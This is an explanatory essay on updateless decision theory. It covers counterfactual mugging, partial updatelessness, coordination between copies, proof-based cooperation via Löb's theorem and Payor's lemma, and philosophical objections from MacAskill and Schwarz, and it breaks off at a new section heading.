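# How much should an agent set aside what it knows in order to coordinate with others that reason as it does?

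## What is updatelessness, and how can it come in degrees?

Updatelessness is a feature of some theories of rational choice. An updateless agent chooses as if it did not yet know certain facts that it does know. It works out which policy looked best before it learned those facts, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might learn. It then takes the action that this policy assigns to what it has learned since. An updateful agent takes the action that looks best given everything it now knows.

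Updatelessness can help agents coordinate. Two agents that reason alike but have seen different things will often choose different plans if each reasons from everything it has seen. If both go back to a state of knowledge they have in common, each can work out the same plan and carry out its own part without communicating. But they then choose the plan using less information than they have. How much knowledge an agent should set aside to coordinate is unsettled. People have debated it mostly in forum posts and comment threads, with a few partial formal results.

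### Expected utility, priors and policies

In the standard account of rational choice, an agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each possible outcome, which is a number measuring how much the agent wants that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking particular facts into account. To condition on a fact, the agent rules out every state of the world in which the fact is false and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. For example, someone who rolls a fair die without seeing the result assigns a prior probability of 1/6 to a six. If they then learn that the number is even, they raise that probability to 1/3.

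AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, calls the ordinary procedure "naive decision theory". Under it, an agent starts from a prior, conditions on the data, computes the expected utility of each action with the new probabilities, and takes the action with the highest. An updateless agent skips the conditioning and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility under the prior.

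Either way, the agent needs a rule for working out what follows from a choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent rates an action by what the action would bring about. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it rates an action by the outcomes it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. These ratings can differ when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause, such as the choice of another person who thinks the same way. Both theories are updateful in their usual forms.

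### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes the case that most discussions of updatelessness start from. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict how people decide, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have handed over the 100 on tails. Omega appears, explains this to the agent, and reports that the coin came up tails.

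Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so it could not have signed a contract that would penalise it for refusing. It will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worth nothing. Parallel worlds do not give it a reason to pay either, because the coin fell the same way in nearly all of them.

Before the toss, the two policies compare like this:

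- Pay if asked: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars.
- Refuse if asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 dollars.

Once the agent conditions on tails, heads has probability zero, so paying is worth −100 dollars and refusing is worth 0. The ranking of the two options reverses only because the probabilities have changed. The agent still wants the same things and has the same view of how Omega works.

Omega does not have to be infallible, either. If its predictions are equally accurate whether the agent would pay or refuse, paying has the higher expected value under the prior as long as that accuracy exceeds 50.5 percent. The threshold is so low because the prize is much larger than the payment.

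CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay once they know the coin fell tails, although both would have agreed if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page of the LessWrong wiki, calls this dynamic inconsistency and adds that how early is early enough depends on the agent's decision theory. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. A CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment then affects the simulation. After the scan it will refuse, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin fell. An EDT agent will still commit after the scan, provided it regards its own choice as good evidence of what the simulated copy does. Either agent may also pay without being updateless if it takes seriously the possibility that it *is* the simulated copy.

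A commenter under Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. While you are out, a prize company comes to your door with its last two tickets, one of them worth 10,000 dollars. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with 100 dollars of his own, picks the losing ticket, and asks you to pay him back. Most people would. But other commenters pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that nothing in the story makes the prize depend on your willingness to repay him. I think these differences matter more than the similarity. The mugging is hard precisely because paying earns no goodwill and because the prize on heads depends on what the agent does on tails.

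That dependence makes the mugging resemble a coordination problem. The agent that sees tails pays, the agent that would have seen heads benefits, and the two cannot talk to each other. The pair does well only if the one that sees tails sticks to a plan that made sense for both.

### From one fact to many

The mugging has a single fact to set aside, whereas any real agent knows a great many things and could set aside some of them and keep the rest. Let I be everything the agent knows, and let S be the part of I that it conditions on when it evaluates policies. The agent picks the policy p that maximises

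E[U(p) | S]

and then does p(I). Here U(p) is the utility that results if the agent follows p, and the expectation uses the prior conditioned on S and on nothing else. The scope of the agent's updatelessness is whatever lies in I but outside S.

If S equals I, the agent is fully updateful and its scope is empty. The agent is fully updateless if S is empty, and partly updateless in all cases in between. The formula doesn't specify how the agent works out the consequences of a policy, so the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning is separate from the choice of S.

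Another case from the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* shows why the choice of S matters. It adds a rival to Omega called No-mega, who asks for nothing. No-mega predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for the money, and pays 10,000 dollars to an agent that would have *refused*. The agent has a box with a probability written on it. With that probability No-mega comes out; otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. Say the number on the box is one half, Omega comes out, and the coin lands tails. The agent's answer then depends on its scope:

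| What the agent conditions on (S) | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the set-up | 2,475 | 5,000 | Refuse |
| Omega came out | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |
| Omega came out and the coin fell tails | −100 | 0 | Refuse |

So the most updateless agent and the most updateful agent both keep their money, for quite different reasons, while the agent in the middle pays. Widening the scope does not push an agent steadily towards paying. It brings more possible situations into the sum, and what those situations reward depends on the prior. Had the number on the box been 20 percent, the first row would have read 3,960 against 2,000, and the most updateless agent would have paid as well. With Nesov's stakes the switch comes at about 33 percent. (A commenter's own calculation gives 9/29, or about 31 percent, because it charges the agent 1,000 dollars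 on tails instead of 100.)

Agents can set aside different facts, so they don't quite fit on a single scale from updateful to updateless. One agent might set aside a coin toss and condition on a weather report while another does the reverse, and neither is more updateless than the other. An agent that knows ten separate facts has 1,024 possible choices of S, and most pairs of these choices have no natural order. Some proposals go beyond a fixed S. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong page that the researcher Abram Demski edited in 2026, describes an approach that allows some changes to the agent's probabilities without full updating.

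### Setting a fact aside is not ignoring it

An updateless agent still learns, despite its name. In the formula, it leaves some facts out of S when it chooses the policy, but it feeds all of I into the policy when it acts. For example, an agent can choose the policy "carry an umbrella if it rains" without conditioning on the weather, and it will still carry an umbrella in the rain.

Wei Dai, the computer engineer who began updateless decision theory (UDT), used an urn in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) to show that an agent can respond to evidence without updating on it. The urn holds five red and five white balls. An agent watches someone draw them one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores its forecasts, so honest and accurate probabilities do best. The agent never conditions on the draws. It chooses a policy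 that maps each history of draws to a forecast, picking the one that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left. After a red first ball, the agent therefore says 4/9, the same forecast it would give if it had conditioned on the draw.

The agreement is no accident, and a little algebra shows when to expect it. Write P(x) for the prior probability of observing x, and V(x, a) for the expected utility of doing a after observing x. If what the agent does after one observation makes no difference to what happens after any other, then

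E[U(p)] = Σ P(x) · V(x, p(x)), summed over all x.

Each term contains only one entry of the policy, so the agent can maximise the terms one by one. Multiplying a term by P(x) does not change which action is best in it. The best entry for x is then simply the action an updateful agent would take on seeing x. In the mugging the sum looks different:

E[U(p)] = ½ · V(tails, p(tails)) + ½ · V(heads, p(tails)).

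The agent's action on tails now appears in both terms, because Omega's payment on heads depends on it. An agent that conditions on tails drops the second term, which contains the 10,000 dollar payment.

AlephNeil draws a similar line using game trees. The ordinary recipe works for any game, however long, that contains only chance and the player's own moves, provided the player forgets nothing. It fails when the player forgets things, and in games with what the post calls "telepathic robots", mechanisms that respond to the player's strategy whether or not the player has acted on it yet. Without such mechanisms or forgetting, the choice of S would hardly matter.

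### Where the theory came from

Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) starts with puzzles about memory loss and self-location, well before any about predictors. In a comment there, he traces his interest to 1997, when he was not interested in AI but was thinking about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied.

The first item on the list is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers say one half and others one third. She is uncertain both about how the coin fell and about which waking this is. Philosophers call the second kind of uncertainty indexical, and Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) explains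 it as uncertainty about where or when you are in the world.

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a message to a mailing list, suggested that an agent could decide what to do without answering such questions. It should consider all the instances of itself that it cannot tell apart from the inside, and ask what would follow if they all made the same choice. Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the coin fell tails. If she always buys, she loses 60 cents on heads and gains 80 cents on tails, since she buys twice. She gains 10 cents on average, so she should buy. If the experimenters let only one purchase stand, she gains only 40 cents on tails. Buying then loses 10 cents on average, so she should decline. She can make both decisions without assigning a probability that this particular waking follows tails.

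The modern theory took shape in 2009. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March and Dai's to 13 August, and notes that Dai's did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai presented his post as an attempt to combine ideas from LessWrong, since he saw little hope that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, would soon publish a related theory of his own.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the position of an AI's decision program, with access to its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data. For each output it might return, the program works out how the possible universes would unfold if it returned that output on those data. It treats those universes as programs too, some of which call it as a subroutine. It never lowers the probability of a universe that its data rule out. But it can leave a universe out of the comparison if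 it never receives those data there and nothing there depends on how it would respond to them, because its choice then makes no difference to that universe. In the mugging, it has to include the universe where the coin fell the other way, because what happens there depends on Omega's prediction of its choice.

Dai later revised this first version, UDT1, into UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal note, writes out both. In UDT1.1, the agent first calculates its best policy without using any input, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input it has received. This is the formula above with S empty.

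In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai himself says he is no longer sure that UDT is "even on the right track". He recalls that it had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and then lists a series of open problems.

### Facts about the world and results of computation

Dai's original proposal already had one of the gaps. To compare its possible outputs, his program has to work out what follows from each of them, which is a mathematical question it may not have time to answer. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for such questions, and said that nobody knew how to build one.

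The general name for this is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation one has not carried out. A person who has never calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably assign a probability of one half to its being even. The definition of pi already determines the digit, so the person could find it by calculation alone, without any new observation. Learning how a coin landed, however, requires an observation. Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about coins well, but it cannot represent uncertainty about the digit of pi because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of one from the outset.

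Both kinds of fact can belong to I. An agent may know how a coin fell, and it may also know a digit of pi, a theorem, or the output of another agent's program. It can easily set aside the coin's result by going back to the even odds it had before the toss. Setting aside a theorem is harder, because the agent needs some account of what it would have believed before it did the mathematics, and it has to choose its policy by doing more mathematics, some of which may lead back to the theorem. An empty S is therefore an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which calculations the agent may use while choosing. The standard example is a counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin, but the same difficulty arises when one agent works out what another will do by studying its program, because it learns the result of a computation. The 2025 version of the LessWrong wiki's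 page on *Updateless Decision Theory* still describes logical uncertainty as lacking a proper formalisation, and names it as the focus of much of the research on UDT.

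## How do agents with the same algorithm coordinate without communicating?

Two agents that run the same algorithm on the same information will make the same choice, and each can know this without hearing from the other. Some problems need no more coordination than that. In others, running the same algorithm is not enough because the agents receive different information or have different stakes in the outcome.

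### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name, according to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Two players each choose once, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss, the players are identical deterministic agents, and each knows that the other is identical. The table gives the payoff to the agent that chooses the row:

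| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent that reasons causally takes the other's choice as fixed, because nothing it does can affect it. Let p be the probability that the other cooperates. Cooperating yields 2p on average, and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is 1 more whatever p is. So both copies defect, and each gets 1.

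But this calculation relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Identical deterministic agents with the same information never choose differently, which leaves only mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each, and mutual defection, worth 1. An agent that treats its choice as the choice of both will therefore cooperate. (Soares and Fallenstein add that the match need not be perfect. If the opponent does the same as the agent 90 percent of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting 1.2.)

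Causal reasoning gives the right answer when a programmer can rewrite only one of the two agents, after the copying but before the game. The programmer should make that agent defect, since the other copy will stay as it was. But a programmer who writes the algorithm that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein think an agent in the middle of the game should make the same choice as the programmer who writes for both. Defenders of causal decision theory think the agent should reason like the programmer who edits a single copy, and many of them accept that this means defecting against a perfect duplicate. Hofstadter (1985) reports that the logician Raymond Smullyan insisted on defecting even against his own clone, although he wavered about his mirror image.

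Nothing so far requires updatelessness, because the copies know the same things and don't need to set any knowledge aside to coordinate. An updateful agent that reasons evidentially also cooperates, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that its copy cooperates.

### Superrationality and shared procedures

Hofstadter called the reasoning that favours cooperation "superrationality". A superrational player in a symmetric game expects equally rational players to reach the same answer, so it picks the answer that is best if everyone gives it.

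Agents with the same algorithm can coordinate by following a shared random rule that leads them to act differently. Hofstadter offered the readers of his *Scientific American* column a lottery with a prize of one million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Each reader could claim any number of entries by writing the number on a postcard. If 10,000 readers all send one entry, the prize shrinks to 100 dollars, and if they all stay out, nobody wins. The superrational solution is for each reader to roll a die with 6,667 faces and enter only if one particular face comes up. The chance that nobody enters is then about 22 percent, but the expected prize is nearly 520,000 dollars, close to the highest possible with any number of faces.

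Most of the actual readers did not do this. Hofstadter received more than 2,000 postcards. Of these, 1,133 claimed a single entry, nine claimed a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros), and others claimed numbers so large that he could not work out which was the largest. These huge claims reduced the prize to practically nothing.

He also had doubts about the argument itself. His clear-headed friends understood it and still defended defection. He wondered whether belief in superrationality might resemble belief in the sentence "This sentence is true", which a person can accept or reject without contradiction. He suggested that existing logic may not settle whether to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and that cooperation may therefore need a new axiom.

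In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2009) summarizes his theory as the instruction to choose as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. Two machines that run the same code on the same input carry out one computation in two places, much as two calculators do when they both multiply seven by eight. An agent that controls the output therefore controls it in both places.

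Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* extends this to programs whose code differs. Let S be the agent's algorithm, and let S′ be another program that always returns the same output as S on the same input. Choosing an output for S then has what Dai calls logical consequences for every program that calls S′, even one that never calls S. These consequences can be partial, for example if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on only some inputs.

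Dai left the task of working out such consequences to his mathematical intuition subroutine. The task is hard because a deterministic algorithm returns exactly one output on a given input, so asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood. Evidential reasoning has the same problem. Given a sufficiently accurate description of the agent, any action it will not take has probability zero, and standard probability theory does not define probabilities conditional on such an event. Soares and Fallenstein concede that the theory of counterfactuals they need does not exist yet. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same objection to a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, which also treats a choice as the output of a function. I think exact copies make good examples because the answer in their case seems obvious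 without a theory.

### Two copies with different numbers

Early in 2010, Dai found a case in which even exact copies fail to coordinate under his original rule. Omega tells an agent that it has just copied the agent and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

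McAllister states the original rule, UDT1, in terms of four ingredients:

- x is the input that the agent receives, which here is its number.
- y is an output that it could return, which here is A or B.
- E is a complete history of how the world might run, and U(E) is the utility of that history.
- M(x, y, E) is the probability that history E would occur if the agent returned y on input x. This is Dai's "mathematical intuition".

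An agent that follows UDT1 calculates, for each possible output y,

EUₓ(y) = Σ M(x, y, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

and returns the y with the highest result. The agent chooses an action only for the input it has received. Whatever it would do on other inputs enters the sum through M.

Take the copy that receives the number 1, and let U be the total that the two copies win. To evaluate A, the agent needs to know what the other copy will do if it returns A itself. M could answer in various ways:

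| M's assumption about the other copy | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the same choice | 0 | 0 |
| It makes the opposite choice | 20 | 20 |
| It is equally likely to do either | 10 | 10 |

Every row is a tie, so the agent might as well choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. The copy that receives the number 2 does the same calculation and breaks the tie in the same way, so both choose A and win nothing. An M that assumes opposite choices doesn't help, because the copies' tie-breaking rule makes that assumption false.

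A designer can make UDT1 succeed here by building into M the assumption that copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Copy 1 then calculates that A is worth 20 and B is worth 0, copy 2 calculates the reverse, and they win. But the designer has then solved the problem for them. M is supposed to be a general procedure for estimating what follows from what, and nothing in Omega's set-up favours this assumption over the reverse.

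Dai's revised rule, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy, here a mapping f from inputs to outputs. M now gives the probability of each history if the agent implements f, so the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

and finds the mapping f\* with the highest result. Only then does it use x, to look up f\*(x). With two numbers and two options there are four mappings:

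| Output on number 1 | Output on number 2 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |

The two mappings worth 20 are still tied. But both copies now break the tie before either has used its number, so they choose the same mapping. If they choose the one listed first, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets 10 dollars.

Under both rules the copies break a tie identically, but under UDT1 the tie is between actions, so they take the same action when they need to take different ones. UDT1.1 has them choose between plans, so they settle on the same plan and each uses its number only to look up its own part. The lottery readers had no such numbers and needed dice to tell them apart. If Dai's copies tossed coins instead of using their numbers, they would choose differently only half the time.

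A game a commenter later proposed shows that the trouble can arise even when only one plan is best. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2, and an experimenter tells each which button to press. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Suppose they know that their instructions differ, and each evaluates an action by assuming the other will press the same button. Alice then expects exactly one of them to obey whichever button she presses. She expects $100 either way, so she sees no reason to follow her instruction. If she compares mappings instead, "press the button you are told to press" is worth $500, more than any other.

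Dai's repair depends on the agents having the same source code and the same preferences. One commenter asked what would happen if Omega labelled the agents ♠ and ♣ and their code differed, since they could then no longer be sure of listing the mappings in the same order. Others suggested using a conventional order of the suits, and someone's web search returned 4,090 results for the suits listed from spades to clubs and 2,950 for the reverse. Dai thought that if logical links between choices are not enough to coordinate two copies that want the same thing, they may never be enough to produce a fair outcome among agents that want different things.

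### A coin and a gift

Even self-interested agents can sometimes use the same method. The following example is the author's own. Ada and Ben run the same decision algorithm, know that they do, and each want only to maximise their own winnings. They will never meet again. A fair coin picks one of them as the giver, who may pay 1 to give the other 3. The receiver has nothing to decide.

| | Ada's gain | Ben's gain |
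|---|---|---|
| Giver gives, before the coin | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = +1 | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = +1 |
| Giver gives, after the coin picks Ada | −1 | +3 |
| Giver refuses, before or after | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, both prefer the policy of giving. Once the coin has picked Ada, she does better by refusing.

Knowing that Ben reasons as she does doesn't help Ada at this point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy cooperates in the game the agent is actually playing, so even an updateful evidential reasoner can expect to benefit. Ben, however, would give to Ada only in the case where the coin picked him. If Ada conditions on the coin, that case has probability zero, just as the winning side of the coin does in counterfactual mugging. She gives only if she chooses her policy without conditioning on who the giver is.

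Ada and Ben both know the coin's result, whereas the numbered copies each had a different number. The result still divides Ada and Ben because it gives them opposite stakes in the plan. So common knowledge is not a reliable guide to which facts a pair of agents can use.

Many other facts don't make the two agents want different things. Suppose both read a notice that the gift is worth only 0.5 today to whoever receives it. Judged from before the toss, giving now has an expected value of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = −0.25 for each agent. Both want to drop the plan, and each can work out that the other does too, so they can act on the notice and still coordinate.

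They also save some work. If they set the notice aside as well, they would have to choose a policy for both kinds of day, which means comparing four policies instead of two. The best policy is to give when the gift is worth 3 and refuse when it is worth 0.5. This prescribes the same action as they would choose using the notice, since what they do on one kind of day has no effect on the other. With ten separate yes-or-no facts like this one, there would be 1,024 situations to plan for, and the agents would have to compare a 309-digit number of policies unless they noticed that they could treat each situation separately.

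Ada and Ben only need to set aside which of them is the giver. They can then reason from a *shared standpoint*, a less informed agent or procedure whose decision each of them can work out and follow. In their case, this is an agent that knows everything they both know except who the giver is. For the numbered copies, it is an agent that has not yet read its number.

This works for Ada and Ben partly because the coin is fair. If the coin picks Ada with probability g, the policy of giving is worth 3(1 − g) − g, or 3 − 4g, to her. That is negative once g exceeds three quarters, so she would reject the policy even before the toss, and the coin's bias would be another fact that sets her interests against Ben's.

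### Proofs about each other's code

The agents described so far coordinate because they run the same algorithm. Separate designers may have no reason to give their agents an algorithm that cooperates. A commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined two people who each build an AI to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither AI can see the other's code. Designers who would defect if they played each other have the same reason to program their AIs to defect.

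*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2022) describes the simplest arrangement for programs that can read each other. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is equal to itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, both players get 2. If one player submits anything else, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Even a causal reasoner can have a reason to submit such a program, because the opponent's program responds to what it reads. But the arrangement is brittle, because if one player adds a blank line to the code, the two programs are no longer equal and both defect.

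*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the test for equality with reasoning about proofs. The basic program of this kind, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. Two FairBots might seem unable to reach a decision, since each first needs to know what the other will do.

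Löb's theorem removes the difficulty. Write □x for "the formal system can prove x". The theorem states that if the system can prove □x → x, then it can prove x, and it holds for the systems of arithmetic that logicians commonly use. Let a stand for "the first program cooperates" and b for "the second program cooperates". The programs may have quite different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, so that □b → a and □a → b. Let x be the statement that both cooperate. If the system can prove x, it can prove both a and b, so both programs will find their proofs and cooperate. This means that □x → x, which the system can prove from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove x, and the programs cooperate, provided that they search long enough to find the proofs. A program that cooperates only when it finds such a proof is also safe from exploitation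 if the system proves nothing false.

Neither program has to run the other. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, sets this against the usual picture in which one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. He prefers a result called Payor's lemma, which he considers simpler and more efficient than Löb's theorem. If the system can prove □(□x → x) → x, then it can prove x. The proof takes six lines:

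1. x → (□x → x), which is a truth of logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because the system can prove line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because the system has now proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

To apply the lemma, let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that everyone will cooperate if there is a proof that they will. Together, the programs satisfy the assumption in line 3, so they all cooperate.

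A reviewer of Critch's post was not convinced that proofs are the right model. The reviewer objected that searching for proofs is intractable in general and that nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond toy cases like FairBot. The reviewer still expected superrationality to have a different mathematical justification.

In proof-based cooperation, the programs do not need to share an algorithm, but each must read the other's code and find a proof about it. Two copies running UDT1.1 can skip this inspection because each knows that the other will compare the same plans and break ties in the same way. Programs with different code may both be willing to cooperate in the numbered game and still disagree about which of the two winning plans to follow.

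After the coin has picked Ada, she could read Ben's code and prove that he would have given her the 3 had it picked him. That proof wouldn't give her a reason to pay either, because paying would still cost her 1 and bring her nothing. She will pay only if her algorithm already follows the policy that looked best before she knew she was the giver.

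## Is it rational to act on less than one knows?

An updateless Ada gives to Ben even after the coin has picked her. Many decision theorists regard this as a plain mistake. They say that Ada and Ben may both wish they were the kind of agent that gives, but that this is no reason for Ada to give now.

### Knowingly taking the worse option

An agent uses probabilities because it doesn't know how things stand. The sceptic argues that once it finds out, it no longer needs the old probabilities. If it then takes an option it can see is worse, because of odds it knows are out of date, it harms itself on purpose. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill states this idea as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of both the state of the world and what each option would yield should take the option that yields the most.

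His target is functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that treats a choice as the output of a function. An FDT agent considers what would be true if its decision function returned a given option. It counts the effect on anyone who predicted that output, even when it can already see how the prediction turned out. In such cases FDT behaves like an updateless theory, and Demski prefers to defend FDT's verdicts in terms of UDT.

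In MacAskill's counterexample, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining what she did. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

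FDT recommends Left. Let D be the number of dollars the agent would pay to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars, because an agent with that policy sees a bomb only when the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right costs about 100 dollars, so Left is the better policy unless D exceeds 10²⁶. But the agent has already seen the bomb, and taking Right would save its life for 100 dollars.

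Schwarz gives a more everyday case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer can ruin someone by revealing an indiscretion and asks for a single payment of one dollar. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions very reliably but not perfectly, so even a person who would refuse may receive a threat. The victim will never be in this position again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because the threat has already arrived and nothing the victim does can change that. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

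Defenders of FDT reply that its followers end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people are compared. Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse lose everything. But among all the people a blackmailer might have threatened, those who would refuse do better. Schwarz accepts the second comparison as a guide for an engineer who wants to build an agent with high lifetime utility, but he doesn't think it settles which choice is rational.

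An engineer could also get the same behaviour by changing what the agent wants. Schwarz suggests a vengeful causal agent, which would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he suggests an agent that cares as much about its clone as about itself. Similarly, if Ada valued Ben's gains as much as her own, giving would be worth −1 + 3 = 2 to her after the toss, and she could give without setting aside anything she knows. In counterfactual mugging, though, concern for others doesn't help, because nobody receives the prize once the coin has landed tails, so the agent would have to value paying in itself.

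In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a person knows that having children would make their own life miserable. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they value even a miserable existence. So FDT recommends having children. An updateless agent could avoid this conclusion by conditioning on its own existence when it chooses its policy. The case therefore counts more against setting aside even the knowledge that one exists than against updatelessness in general.

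### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The LessWrong wiki faults updateful agents for dynamic inconsistency, since before the toss they would agree to pay Omega on tails, but after seeing tails they would refuse. Philosophers apply the term more narrowly, to an agent that adopts a plan and later fails to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* surveys a literature that calls this kind of agent a *naive* chooser. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best plan it can expect to follow. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out.

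Suppose that Omega explains the game before the toss and offers a contract, for 1,000 dollars, that would force the agent to pay on tails. The three choosers then do as follows:

| Chooser | Buys the contract? | On tails | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No, because it expects to pay anyway | Refuses | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Yes, because it expects to refuse otherwise | Pays | 3,950 |
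| Resolute | No, because it will pay anyway | Pays | 4,950 |

If Omega offers no contract, the sophisticated chooser foresees that it will refuse Omega, so refusing is the only plan it can adopt. It follows that plan and is therefore dynamically consistent. A defender of updatelessness needs some objection to it other than dynamic inconsistency.

Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in a 1990 book, and David Gauthier (1997) and Lara Buchak (2013) have interpreted it in their own ways. Sometimes resoluteness seems to be an ability to bind oneself from within, which would be a free version of Omega's contract. At other times it seems to be the view that an agent has reason to judge its options partly by the plan it is carrying out. A person can have the ability without holding the view, or the reverse. Someone with a strong will might carry out a plan they now consider pointless,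 and someone who thinks the plan still gives them a reason might be too weak to act on it.

Neither reading quite covers Nesov's original case, in which the agent had never heard of the game before the toss. The agent had made no plan, so a resolute chooser has nothing to carry out. Updatelessness demands more than resolute choice, because it requires the agent to follow the plan it *would* have made.

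In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, Schwarz explains why he thinks even an actual plan lacks this authority. His example is Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. An opaque box holds 100 dollars if a highly reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. If she expected the agent to take a transparent box as well, the opaque box is empty. The transparent box is always empty. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether she predicted correctly. A bet that she did wins 25 or loses 75, and a bet that she didn't wins 75 or loses 25. The totals are:

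| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

A causal reasoner choosing among whole plans would not plan to bet that she was right, because whatever she predicted, the fourth row beats the first and the second beats the third. But when the time comes to bet, it is almost sure that she was right, so it bets that she was. Under the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz prefers, a sophisticated agent takes one box and then bets that she was right, even though it knows that the fourth row would have paid 50 more.

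Schwarz sees nothing wrong here, because the agent never controls both choices at once and so should treat its later choice as it would treat another person's. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Schwarz therefore thinks that evaluating whole plans gives the agent a choice it doesn't have.

The example is less damaging to an agent that treats the prediction as depending on its own choice. That agent expects roughly 125, 75, 25 and −25 from the four rows, so it plans the first and has no reason to depart from it. But Schwarz's point about control still applies to Ada. The policy of giving looks good because of what Ben would have done if the toss had gone the other way, and she cannot now change how it landed.

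### When free information does harm

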